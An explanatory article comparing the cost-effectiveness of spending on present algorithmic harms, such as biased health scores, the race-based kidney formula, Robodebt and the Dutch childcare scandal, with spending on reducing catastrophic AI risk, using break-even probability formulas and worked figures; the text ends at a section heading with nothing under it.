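# Expected-value comparisons of spending on present AI harms and on catastrophic AI risk

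## What is being compared, and in what units

Artificial intelligence already harms people. Software that scores benefit claims can cut off families who did nothing wrong, fraudsters clone voices to empty bank accounts, and some workers lose pay or jobs to automated systems. Some researchers also think that much more capable AI could one day kill most of humanity or permanently take control from it. Work on both problems is short of money and skilled people. Expected-value comparisons estimate where one more dollar, or one more hour of work, would do more good.

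A funder with $1 million to give could pay lawyers and auditors to find and correct biased decisions in a benefit system, or she could pay for research and policy work meant to make an AI catastrophe less likely. A policy analyst deciding how to spend a free year faces the same choice. The benefit work will probably help some identifiable people within a year or two. The catastrophe work has a small chance of preventing enormous harm, but it will probably have no observable effect. To compare the options, either of them needs a way to weigh small probabilities and a unit that can measure both a restored benefit payment and an averted catastrophe.

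### Expected value and the next dollar

The expected value of an action is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose one grant will certainly prevent 10 deaths, while another has a 1% chance of preventing 2,000 deaths and a 99% chance of achieving nothing. The first has an expected value of 10 deaths prevented and the second has an expected value of 20 (0.01 × 2,000), so the second ranks higher. The careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, scores a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as a project sure to solve a tenth of it, but acknowledges that people who dislike risk may not value the two equally.

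A grant can at best reduce the probability of an AI catastrophe, not eliminate it, so the calculation multiplies the loss by the *change* in probability. If a programme lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 5% to 4.99%, its expected benefit is 0.01% of the loss.

The size of a problem is a poor guide to what the marginal dollar, the next one added to current spending, will achieve. Cancer causes 8% of the world's ill health and malaria 2.7%, by 80,000 Hours' figures, yet two of the four top charities of GiveWell (2021), which rates charities by what they achieve per dollar, fight malaria and none fights cancer. Even within malaria, what a dollar achieves depends on how much has already been given. In GiveWell's example, a charity can spend $1 million on nets for the worst-hit areas, saving 200 lives at $5,000 each, and then a further $2 million in areas with less malaria, saving 250 lives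 at $8,000 each. The average cost over the $3 million is about $6,700 per life, but a donor who gives after the first million pays $8,000, because the cheaper opportunity has already been funded.

Costs also rise over decades. In *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, 80,000 Hours estimates that wider childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa would have saved lives for about $300 each in the 2000s, while the cheapest life-saving programmes today cost roughly $3,000 per life.

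Arguments about AI can easily confuse the size of a harm with how much additional spending would reduce it. A catastrophe that killed everyone would be about as large a harm as possible, but its size does not tell us whether another $1 million would make it less likely. Similarly, a count of everyone biased software has wronged does not show how many of them one more auditor would help.

### DALYs, lives, dollars and basis points

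Health agencies count illness and death together in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each equal to one lost year of healthy life. The World Health Organization calculates the total for a disease by adding the years people lose through early death and the healthy years they lose through disability. Some studies instead use quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count years of full health gained.

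A life-equivalent is an amount of benefit equal in value to preventing one death. The number of DALYs in it depends on who would have died. An American aged 40 has on average 40.7 years left, according to *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley 2026), which sets out the values the US health department uses in cost-benefit work. So 40 DALYs per life-equivalent is a reasonable round figure, though too low for a small child. 80,000 Hours equates 100 QALYs with two lives in one table and three in another, which works out to 50 and about 33 QALYs per life, on either side of 40.

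Governments convert lives into money using the value of a statistical life. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 for a reduction in risk that means one fewer death among them over the next year. Together they would pay $10 million, which is the value of one statistical life, not the price of a particular person's life. Current official figures are higher. Kearsley gives $14.1 million for 2026, with a range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million, and the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012. A round $10 million is within Kearsley's range and keeps the arithmetic easy.

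A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, so a fall in the probability of catastrophe from 5% to 4.99% is one basis point. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* uses this unit for asteroids, giving the cost of reducing the probability of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. Basis points measure absolute changes, not relative ones. Cutting a 5% risk by 1% of its value lowers it to 4.95%, a fall of five basis points, so mistaking it for a cut of one basis point throws a calculation off by a factor of five.

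The table's conversions between these units are illustrative. They assume 8 billion people alive, 40 healthy years lost per death, a value of $10 million per statistical life in every country, and no value for people not yet born.

| Benefit | Life-equivalents | DALYs averted | Dollar value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One death prevented | 1 | 40 | $10 million |
| One DALY averted | 0.025 | 1 | $250,000 |
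| $1 million of fraud losses prevented | 0.1 | 4 | $1 million |
| One basis point off the probability of extinction | 800,000 | 32 million | $8 trillion |
| One basis point off the probability of an event that kills 5 billion | 500,000 | 20 million | $5 trillion |

The method that produces the trillions is less strained than it seems. Shulman and Thornley note in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that studies of the value of a statistical life often ask what people would pay to lower their own risk of dying by 1 in 10,000, which is exactly one basis point. Applying the American price worldwide is the weaker assumption. Kearsley's values rise in step with real earnings, and by the same logic people in poorer countries would pay far less, so $8 trillion overstates what the world would pay. Income also distorts the fraud row, but in the other direction. The conversion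 treats $1,000 stolen from someone living on benefits the same as $1,000 stolen from the average American, although the first theft does more damage.

Discounting, which gives later years less weight than earlier ones, can also make figures in the DALY column incomparable. At a 3% annual rate, the 40.7 years that remain at age 40 shrink to 23.1, so Kearsley gets $611,000 per year of life. Dividing the same $14.1 million by the undiscounted years gives about $346,000. Discounted and undiscounted DALYs are therefore different units with the same name. The 80,000 Hours scoring table sets one basis point of extinction risk equal to 10 million QALYs, about a third of the figure above, though 80,000 Hours calls such trade-offs extremely uncertain.

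The last reference point is the global-health benchmark, which is the cost of saving a life through the health charities with the best evidence. GiveWell's averages for grants made from 2022 to 2024 range from $3,500 to $5,500 per life. At a round figure of $5,000, the funder's $1 million would save about 200 lives if she gave it to these charities. This benchmark differs from the value of a statistical life, which is what a benefit is worth to the people who receive it. A safety rule that cost $1 million per life saved would have benefits about ten times its costs in an American cost-benefit test, but the health charities could save about 200 lives with the same money.

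### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Good done per extra dollar is hard to estimate in one go. 80,000 Hours breaks it into three factors. Scale is the good that comes from solving a given share of the problem. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the share of the problem that a given increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness depends on how little is already being spent, since the smaller the current budget, the larger the percentage increase that one dollar buys. Multiplied together, they give

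$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}}=\frac{\text{good done}}{\%\text{ of problem solved}}\times\frac{\%\text{ of problem solved}}{\%\text{ more resources}}\times\frac{\%\text{ more resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}$$

The percentage of the problem solved and the percentage of extra resources each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so both cancel, leaving good done per dollar.

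Suppose, to use invented numbers, that ending wrongful automated benefit decisions in some country would be worth 10,000 life-equivalents, or 100 for each 1% of the problem solved. Suppose also that 1% more resources would solve 0.2% of the problem, and that current spending is $50 million. Another $1 million would then be a 2% increase and would produce 100 × 0.2 × 2 = 40 life-equivalents, at $25,000 each. If current spending were $500 million and nothing else changed, the same $1 million would produce 4 life-equivalents. 80,000 Hours thinks most fields behave roughly this way, so that progress is about ten times harder when a field has ten times the resources, though it allows that returns can rise while a field is still tiny.

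For a catastrophe, solving 1% of the problem means removing 1% of its probability, so the probability is part of scale. Tractability is then the elasticity of risk, the percentage fall in the probability of catastrophe from a 1% rise in spending. For the analyst, the unit is an extra year of work rather than an extra dollar. Years of work are less interchangeable than dollars, since 80,000 Hours estimates that the best people in a field often achieve 10 to 100 times as much as the median. If an analyst is far better suited to one side, that alone may decide the comparison for her.

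The method is easy to bias, even by accident. Narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, as 80,000 Hours warns, because whoever draws the boundary can draw it around the best opportunities. Comparing "AI catastrophe" with one notoriously faulty benefit algorithm favours work on the algorithm, while comparing "AI bias" in general with one promising safety laboratory favours the laboratory. The boundary must also be the same for every factor. Counting the harm from all automated decisions, but only the spending on benefit systems, makes the field look far more neglected than it is.

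### Which catastrophe

Published probabilities of an AI disaster refer to at least three different events. The first is human extinction. The second is what Shulman and Thornley call a "global catastrophe", an event that kills at least 5 billion people but could leave survivors who recover. The third is a permanent loss of human control to AI systems, which might kill few people or none. The philosopher Toby Ord's term "existential catastrophe" covers anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential. It includes extinction and a permanent loss of control, but excludes a disaster that kills billions if humanity ever recovers, even after millennia.

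A probability can depend heavily on which event it describes. Shulman and Thornley report that Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years at about 5%, which is 50 times his estimate of about 0.1% for an existential catastrophe from nuclear war. Estimates for AI often combine different outcomes. In a survey of machine-learning researchers that Shulman and Thornley cite, the median answer was 5% for human extinction *or* permanent and severe disempowerment. We can't tell from that figure how many deaths to multiply it by. If people lived on without control of their future, the loss would register as close to zero DALYs, and valuing it in life-equivalents would require a moral judgement, which health statistics can't provide.

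Shulman and Thornley include Ord's 10% probability of existential catastrophe from AI in their total probability of events that kill at least 5 billion people, although some of that 10% may cover futures in which most people survive.

### Where the calculations came from

Richard Posner, an American judge, argued in a 2004 book for applying ordinary cost-benefit analysis to unlikely disasters, and Shulman and Thornley cite him as a precedent. *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (Matheny, 2007) estimated the cost-effectiveness of protecting humanity from extinction-level asteroids. Counting all future human lives, it put the cost at about $2.50 per life-year saved, as reported by the Lifeboat Foundation. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) quotes Matheny's conclusion that even if humanity had only a generation left, ordinary values of a statistical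 life would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on asteroid defence. Newberry's *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects* later built directly on Matheny's asteroid work, and other researchers produced similar studies of climate change and pandemics.

Most public argument about AI priorities does not use expected-value calculations. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that called for making AI extinction risk a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability or cost. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues objected in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* that such a priority would draw money and attention away from workers, privacy and biased decision systems, and that work on present dangers would also help against the distant ones. They call extinction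 by a rogue superintelligence "extremely unlikely" without giving a probability. The phrase could mean one in a thousand or one in a billion, and those two figures could easily lead a funder to opposite decisions.

Richards and colleagues rightly point out that if extinction counts as an infinite loss, any probability above zero makes it outrank everything else. But the deaths of 8 billion people are a finite loss, so there is a break-even probability below which spending on the benefit system has the higher expected value.

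Most quantitative studies leave out the benefit system. Shulman and Thornley compare spending on catastrophe prevention with what Americans would pay for their own safety, and therefore with the other things they could buy. They also compare it with transport and environmental rules. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has a model that compares work on existential risk with global health programmes. Neither comparison includes an audit of a benefit algorithm, a scam-warning service or legal help for workers underpaid by software, so the funder has to estimate the value of such work from evaluations of individual programmes, few of which report results in lives or DALYs.

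## The break-even condition, with worked numbers

Suppose the funder has an estimate, however rough, of what the benefit work costs per life-equivalent. She can then work out how likely an AI catastrophe must be before her next dollar would do more good there. The calculation has five inputs:

- *N*, the number of people the catastrophe would kill, here everyone alive, or 8.2 billion
- *p*, the probability of the catastrophe over some period if spending stays as it is
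- *S*, total spending on preventing it over that same period
- *e*, the elasticity of risk, or the percentage fall in *p* from a 1% rise in *S*
- *c*, the cost per life-equivalent of the present-harm programme

One extra dollar raises spending by a fraction 1/*S*. By the definition of elasticity, the risk then falls by a fraction *e*/*S* of itself, which in absolute terms is *p* × *e*/*S*. With *N* people at stake, the dollar saves *N* × *p* × *e*/*S* lives in expectation. In the present-harm programme the same dollar saves 1/*c*. Setting the two equal and solving for *p* gives the break-even probability:

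$$\frac{N\,p\,e}{S}=\frac{1}{c}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p^{*}=\frac{S}{e\,N\,c}$$

The dollar does more good against the catastrophe if the real probability is higher than the break-even probability, and more good against present harms if it is lower.

This example uses round assumptions of *S* = $1 billion and *e* = 0.01. An elasticity of 0.01 means that 1% more money, or $10 million, would lower a 5% risk to 4.9995%. Doubling the budget would lower it only to about 4.97%. Against an alternative that saves a life for $5,000, the break-even probability is $1 billion ÷ (0.01 × 8.2 billion × $5,000), or 0.24%. The table repeats the calculation for costlier programmes and lower elasticities. Its figures are illustrative and do not come from a published study.

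| Cost per life-equivalent | *e* = 0.01 | *e* = 0.001 | *e* = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 (global-health benchmark) | 0.24% | 2.4% | 24% |
| $100,000 | 0.012% | 0.12% | 1.2% |
| $1 million | 0.0012% | 0.012% | 0.12% |

If the risk is 5% and the elasticity is 0.01, the funder's $1 million saves about 4,100 lives in expectation when she spends it on preventing the catastrophe. At an elasticity of 0.0001, it saves 41. The same money would save 200 lives through the health charities, or 10 through a benefit programme at $100,000 per life-equivalent. So at the lower elasticity, catastrophe work saves about four times as many lives as the benefit programme but only about a fifth as many as the health charities. A funder who can give anywhere should therefore compare both options with the $5,000 row, while one who can only choose between the two kinds of AI work should use the row for her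 own programme.

The probability and the spending must cover the same period. If $1 billion is one year's spending and *p* is the chance of a catastrophe within ten years, then *S* is $10 billion and every entry in the table is ten times as high. Comparing the probability for a whole century with one year's budget makes the marginal dollar look about a hundred times better than it is.

### Which input moves the answer most

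The formula only multiplies and divides, so a tenfold error in any input moves the break-even probability tenfold. Some inputs are more uncertain than others. *N* is nearly fixed. Even if the catastrophe killed 5 billion people instead of everyone, the break-even probability would rise only from 0.24% to 0.4%. Spending is less certain because it depends on who counts as working on the problem. NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, estimates that the AI safety community has between 300 and 10,000 people. He is a forecaster who did this work for SoGive, a charity evaluator, some years before publishing it.

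For any given present-harm programme, the elasticity is the input most likely to determine the result. The cost per life-equivalent has the widest range in the table, a factor of 200 against 100 for the elasticity, but much of that range reflects real differences between programmes. An evaluator can narrow it for a particular programme by counting whom it helped and by how much. Nobody can narrow the elasticity's range this way because, as NunoSempere points out, a randomised trial would need several copies of the world with a different strategy in each. He guesses that the AI safety community has so far reduced existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%, a 200-fold range for work already done. The elasticity could also be zero, in which case no probability of catastrophe would justify spending the dollar on reducing the risk.

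### What it costs to save a life

The $5,000 in the table's top row is a round figure for averages that differ by programme. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) puts the cost per life saved at $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash payments that encourage childhood vaccination and $5,500 for malaria nets. A cruder estimate gives a similar figure. According to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026), it directed $427 million in its last reporting year and expects to save about 86,000 lives, or roughly $5,000 per life. This somewhat overstates the cost, because the $427 million covers all grants while the 86,000 covers only those meant mainly to prevent deaths.

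These prices are much higher than the cost of a net or a pill because most recipients would have survived anyway. In GiveWell's (2024) example from Nigeria, $3,000 buys 2,189 monthly courses of malaria medicine at $1.37 each, which protect 498 young children for a season. Without the medicine, GiveWell would expect 4.1 malaria deaths a year among these children and the older children around them, including 2.9 in the malaria season. The medicine prevents 46% of the deaths in that season, or 1.3. GiveWell then lowers this figure to 1.0 because its donation leads other funders to move some of their money elsewhere. Estimates for catastrophe work need the same correction. If another donor would have funded the safety laboratory anyway, the grant adds less to total spending than its face value.

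These figures are all averages, but the break-even condition needs the cost of saving the next life. In 2025 GiveWell generally considered funding only programmes that were at least 8 times as cost-effective as its benchmark of giving cash to poor households, and its average grant was about 16 times as cost-effective as that benchmark. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) reports that GiveWell has since lowered the bar to 6 times. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, expects its own extra money to lower GiveWell's marginal returns.

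GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* includes a Nigerian example in which a nets programme 15 times as good as cash saves a life for about $4,300. With the same mix of benefits, a programme at the bar, 6 times as good as cash, would save a life for roughly $11,000. At that price, the break-even probability in the table's top left cell falls from 0.24% to 0.11%.

Adjusting for the ages of the people saved, however, raises the break-even probability. Health charities mostly save young children, who lose more years by dying than the average victim of a catastrophe would. GiveWell expects its $96 million nets grant to prevent about 17,000 deaths of children under five and 10,000 deaths of older people. If each child gains 60 healthy years and each older person gains 40, the same as the average person alive today, the average life saved is worth about 53 years. The cost of 40 years, one life-equivalent,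 then drops from $5,000 to $3,800, and the break-even probability rises from 0.24% to 0.32%. The nets also raise the children's later incomes, which GiveWell puts at 18% to 39% of the total benefit depending on the place. Counting that would raise the break-even probability further.

Coefficient Giving's bar for health grants is $100 per year of healthy life. At 40 years per life-equivalent, that is $4,000 per life-equivalent, with no need to adjust for age, and the break-even probability is 0.30%. None of these corrections changes the answer by much more than a factor of two, which is small compared with the hundredfold range for the elasticity, so $5,000 is adequate as a round benchmark.

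### The most to pay for a basis point

The same condition can also be written as a price. One basis point off the probability that everyone dies saves 820,000 lives in expectation. If a rival programme saves lives at *c* dollars each, then catastrophe work is the better buy only when a basis point costs less than

$$0.0001\times N\times c$$

The break-even cost of a basis point is $4.1 billion at $5,000 per life. If the alternative costs $100,000 per life-equivalent, it rises to $82 billion, and at $1 million it is $820 billion. The probability (*p*), elasticity (*e*) and spending (*S*) determine the actual cost of a basis point, which is 0.0001 × *S* ÷ (*p* × *e*). With a 5% risk and $1 billion of spending, that is $200 million at an elasticity of 0.01 and $20 billion at 0.0001.

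Such a figure is a rate for the next dollar, and reading it as the price of a bulk purchase can be misleading. The $20 billion is twenty times the field's total spending in this example. If the elasticity stayed at 0.0001 while spending grew that much, the money would reduce the risk by only about 0.15 of a basis point.

In 2021 someone asked on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as possible with their money or careers, how many dollars readers would trade off against a 0.01% chance of existential catastrophe. NunoSempere collects the answers along with some later figures. A commenter called Khorton gave $3.5 billion, which is what the formula above gives with 7 billion people instead of 8.2 billion. Another, Linch, gave roughly $100 million to $1 billion, based on a gut feeling about the available grants.

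NunoSempere himself answered "upwards of $70B". He started from the same 7 billion people and $5,000, but counted the population again in every future year and gave each year 5% less weight than the one before. Adding up the years multiplies $3.5 billion by 20. This method values the future, but it also counts the full cost of saving a life for every year a person lives, so someone with 40 years left is counted many times. That makes the $70 billion an unfair comparison with a charity that spends $5,000 once to save all the years a child has left.

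The $20 billion figure comes from Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2021), *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. She estimated $200 trillion per world saved, and $20 billion is a ten-thousandth of that. Unlike the forum answers, her figure came from Open Philanthropy's estimate of what it could achieve by spending billions on faster research responses to new pathogens, which it regarded as a conservative floor for what its last dollars could do. The $20 billion is therefore closer to a cost than to a valuation. Divided by 820,000 lives, it comes to about $24,000 per life, nearly five times the global-health benchmark. On these figures, a donor who counts only people alive today should prefer the nets, but one who gives enough weight to future generations could prefer the pathogen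 research. That seems to be the comparison Open Philanthropy had in mind.

### Three meanings of one price

The answers differ so much partly because people were answering different questions. NunoSempere distinguishes three possible meanings of a dollar figure per basis point.

A dollar figure for one basis point of existential risk reduction can mean three things. The first is the value of the lives saved. He suggests $50,000 to $100,000 or more for a year of life, which at 40 years per person comes to between $1.6 trillion and $3.3 trillion per basis point. The second is the cost of saving the same number of lives through near-term giving, which is the $4.1 billion. The third is the going price, the least a funder has to pay for a basis point at the best project that still needs money. His ambitious target for the going price is about $5.4 million, about 760 times lower than the near-term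 figure. It assumes that funders spend everything they have, which he estimated at $3 billion to $15 billion, and in return remove all existential risk, which he estimated at 7% to 30%.

He explains the difference with headphones. A good pair was worth at least $6,000 to him in better mental health and productivity, and he would have paid that if he had to. But excellent headphones cost under $500, so paying $6,000 would have been a mistake.

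A funder can make the same mistake with a basis point. Suppose a project offers one for $1 billion. It looks like a bargain against the $4.1 billion threshold, at about $1,200 per life. But if other projects sell basis points at $100 million each, the funder has paid ten times too much and given up nine basis points. NunoSempere suspects that people have often confused these two comparisons, and that this has inflated the value they put on projects meant to protect the long-term future. The threshold from near-term giving is useful for choosing between causes, but it is far too high for choosing among projects within the catastrophe field.

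Using the value of a life to choose between causes leads to an even larger error. In an American cost-benefit test, a project that cost $1 trillion per basis point would have benefits eight times its costs, yet it would spend about 240 times as much per life saved as the health charities do.

NunoSempere also proposes a ceiling of about $3 billion per basis point, which he reaches without using the price of malaria nets. He imagines 10 million to 100 million people working for 5 to 50 years, at $20,000 to $200,000 a year each, to bring a risk down from 100% to zero. He would reject a project that costs more than this ceiling per basis point, because the same approach could not solve the problem even with all of humanity behind it. The ceiling is close to the $4.1 billion, so a catastrophe project that only just beats the health charities is also close to grossly inefficient by his standard.

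### Future people, backfire and shared benefits

*N* counts only people alive today. Anyone who also values people not yet born should use a larger *N*, which lowers the break-even probability in proportion. For example, counting one future person for each living person doubles *N* and halves the break-even probability.

The formula also assumes a positive elasticity, but safety work could backfire. NunoSempere is unsure whether the AI safety community has done more good than harm, since its warnings may have drawn unscrupulous people to a powerful technology. He notes that the rationality community, a movement with close ties to AI safety, was involved in the creation of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He considers technical research relatively harmless, and thinks attracting attention to AI may matter less now that everyone has noticed it.

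The expected elasticity accounts for the chance that spending backfires. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the elasticity is 0.01 and a 40% chance that it is −0.01, in which case extra spending raises the risk by as much as it would otherwise have lowered it. The expected elasticity is then 0.002, and the break-even probability at $5,000 per life rises fivefold, from 0.24% to 1.2%. If the two values were equally likely, the expected elasticity would be zero, and the spending would not break even at any probability of catastrophe.

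Finally, the derivation counts only one kind of benefit per dollar. Methods developed to find bias in a benefit algorithm may also help to detect dangerous behaviour in a more capable system. Suppose a dollar of present-harm work lowers the risk of catastrophe by a share *s* of what a dedicated dollar would achieve. The dedicated dollar's advantage in reducing that risk is then only 1 − *s* of its full effect, so the break-even probability rises to *p*\*/(1 − *s*). If *s* is one half, the break-even probability doubles, to 0.49% in the table's top left cell. It falls when safety research also reduces fraud or bias, because the dedicated dollar then produces some of the present benefit too.

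## What a dollar achieves against biased and wrongful automated decisions

The funder still needs *c*, the cost per life-equivalent of her benefit work. Nobody appears to have published such a figure for algorithmic fairness, the field that tries to find and correct biased automated decisions, so an estimate has to start from individual cases in which someone exposed a faulty system and its owners changed it.

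### A health algorithm that predicted spending

Many American hospitals use software to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores from one widely used program with patients' health, using records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8.

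The program was biased because its developers had trained it to predict medical spending, which insurance claims record in detail, while hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably in part because they had less access to care. So the program predicted spending accurately but underestimated illness in Black patients, even though it had no data on race.

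The study's best-known result is from a simulation in which correcting the bias raised the Black share of patients who get extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. Retraining had a smaller effect. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top group under a new model that predicted spending and 26.7% under one that predicted chronic illness. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

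None of these figures measures how many patients received better care. Places in such programmes are also scarce, so a sicker patient who gets in may displace a healthier one. In that case, the gain is only the difference between how much the programme helps each of them.

The work was probably cheap. A health foundation paid for the study, and NIHCM's summary of it, *Research Insights*, reports that the researchers offered to help other developers for free. Suppose the work cost $1 million. That money would avert 8,000 DALYs at the global-health benchmark. Tools of this type score about 200 million Americans a year, by industry estimates. If the study had led to all of these tools being corrected, an average gain of about 20 minutes of healthy life per person would have matched the health charities. No evaluation could detect an effect that small, and nobody knows whether the true average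 is above or below 20 minutes.

### Waiting time for a kidney

American laboratories used to adjust their estimates of kidney function for race. One version of the formula raised every Black patient's result by 21%. Patients who are not yet on dialysis start accumulating waiting time for a transplant when their result falls to 20 or below. A Black patient whose result would otherwise have been 18 was given 21.8, which was too high to start accumulating waiting time. The formula is a simple equation, not AI, but its removal is the best-measured correction of a biased formula among these cases.

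The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the rules for American transplant waiting lists, banned the race adjustment in July 2022. From January 2023 it also required hospitals to restore the waiting time Black patients had lost because of it. HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* (2026) reports on a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, who found that 21,119 people had regained a median of 1.7 years by June 2025. The transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, then gradually fell. The rate for everyone else did not change significantly. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) adds that 7,484 of the people who regained time received a kidney during the study, though many would have received one anyway.

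Official data in *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) show that Black patients received 28.4% of kidney transplants in the two years before the ban and 30.2% in the two years after. At the old share, they would have received about 980 fewer of the 54,621 later transplants. Some of that increase probably has other causes, since the Black share of new registrations also rose slightly.

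There is no clear effect on survival. Deaths on the waiting list fell by 17% among Black candidates and 19% among White candidates, and Li cautions that the policy may not explain the fall. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* that restored waiting time "undoubtedly saved the lives" of Black patients, but their study covers one Chicago hospital and has no comparison group.

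The Chicago study gives a rough idea of the cost. Hospital staff spent a year searching old records for 274 patients and restored waiting time to 109 of them. For another 104, they could not find the necessary laboratory results. If the search took between one and three full-time employees at $100,000 each, it cost roughly $900 to $2,800 per patient helped. At that rate, the national effort would have cost $19 million to $58 million, or $20,000 to $59,000 for each of the 980 extra transplants.

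If each transplant adds ten healthy years, four transplants make one life-equivalent, which costs about $80,000 to $240,000. But donated kidneys are scarce, and a kidney that goes to one patient may be lost to another. If all 980 transplants came at the expense of other patients who would have gained just as much, the policy added no healthy years in total. Khazanchi and colleagues found no significant loss to other candidates, but 980 is only 2.6% of the number of transplants those candidates received, so a loss of that size would be easy to miss.

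### Families and claimants wrongly accused

Wrongful accusations leave a clearer financial record. In the Netherlands, the tax authority used software to score childcare-benefit claims for risk, and foreign nationality could raise the score. Officials then often demanded back a whole year's benefit over a minor error. According to the Dutch government's update *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026), 69,000 people came forward and more than 43,000 were victims. The victims received over €40,000 each on average, or more than €1.7 billion in all. About 19,000 parents have also claimed for further losses, such as a home or a job.

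The number of victims is in dispute. *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (Hart van Nederland, 2026) relays an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources believe that the finance ministry wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. That would leave about 23,000. But the count covers only parents, and *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026), a set of parliamentary questions, cites a ruling that the state is also liable for harm to an affected parent's children.

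The error in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, was simpler. The scheme took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and so to have hidden income. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. The government refunded the money, paid A$112 million in compensation and agreed in 2025 to pay a further A$475 million.

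In Michigan, an unemployment-insurance system called MiDAS accused claimants of fraud between 2013 and 2015, often without any human check. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of the system's fully automated fraud findings and reversed 93% of them. Michigan refunded about $21 million and agreed to a $20 million settlement. Together, these come to about $1,000 for each of the roughly 40,000 people falsely accused, a small fraction of the Dutch average. Differences in harm alone can't explain so wide a gap, so compensation is a weak measure of what the victims lost.

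Earlier detection would have cost little compared with the compensation. Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Kabinet* (2026) reports that the Dutch benefits agency has a budget of €178 million for 1,840 full-time posts, or about €97,000 per post. At that rate, twenty reviewers could have worked for five years for under €10 million, less than 1% of the eventual compensation. The affair also damaged legitimate enforcement. The agency stopped its intensive checks in 2020 and only began to restart them in 2025.

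But detection alone may achieve nothing. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that Robodebt's averaging method was unlawful, and the scheme still ran until a legal-aid client's test case forced a concession in 2019. In the Netherlands, a tax-authority lawyer, Sandra Palmen, wrote in 2017 that the agency had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but her superiors set the memo aside. A funder who pays for an audit therefore also needs someone with the power to make the agency act on it.

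### From the Dutch affair to a cost per life-equivalent

The example is a hypothetical independent review of the Dutch system, paid for by the funder before most of the damage occurred. The table shows the review's cost per life-equivalent under favourable and unfavourable assumptions, counting one euro as one dollar and valuing a life-equivalent at $10 million. The harm prevented, the chance of success and the cost of the review are illustrative guesses.

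| Assumption | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Families harmed | 43,000 | 23,000 |
| Loss per family | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Share of harm that early correction prevents | 50% | 25% |
| Chance that the project brings about the correction | 20% | 5% |
| Cost of the project | $2 million | $10 million |
| Expected loss prevented | $172 million | $5.75 million |
| Life-equivalents gained | 17.2 | 0.575 |
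| **Cost per life-equivalent** | **$116,000** | **$17 million** |

In the unfavourable case, the project does not recover its cost. In the favourable case, it returns $86 for every dollar. It is still about 23 times as expensive per life-equivalent as the health charities, which puts it close to the $100,000 row of the break-even table.

The chance of success is the easiest figure to inflate, because the Dutch affair is famous. A funder in 2013 would not have known which of many government systems would ruin families. A 20% chance of success could be the product of a 50% chance that the system she picks has a serious fault, a 50% chance that the agency acts on the finding and an 80% chance that nobody else would have exposed the fault in time. If only one system in eight has a serious fault, the chance of success falls to 5%. Dividing the benefits of successful audits by the cost of those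 audits alone leaves out the money spent on audits that found nothing or that agencies ignored.

Credit is also hard to assign. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, studied 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease and linked the removal of the race adjustment to earlier eligibility for a transplant. Obayemi and colleagues describe other contributions, including growing outside pressure and a joint task force of 97 experts and patients. If each contributor claims the full benefit, the same 980 transplants are counted many times. A better measure of each contribution is how much later the change would have come without it. If the Zelnick study brought the change forward by a month, its share is about 40 transplants.

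### When the victims are poor

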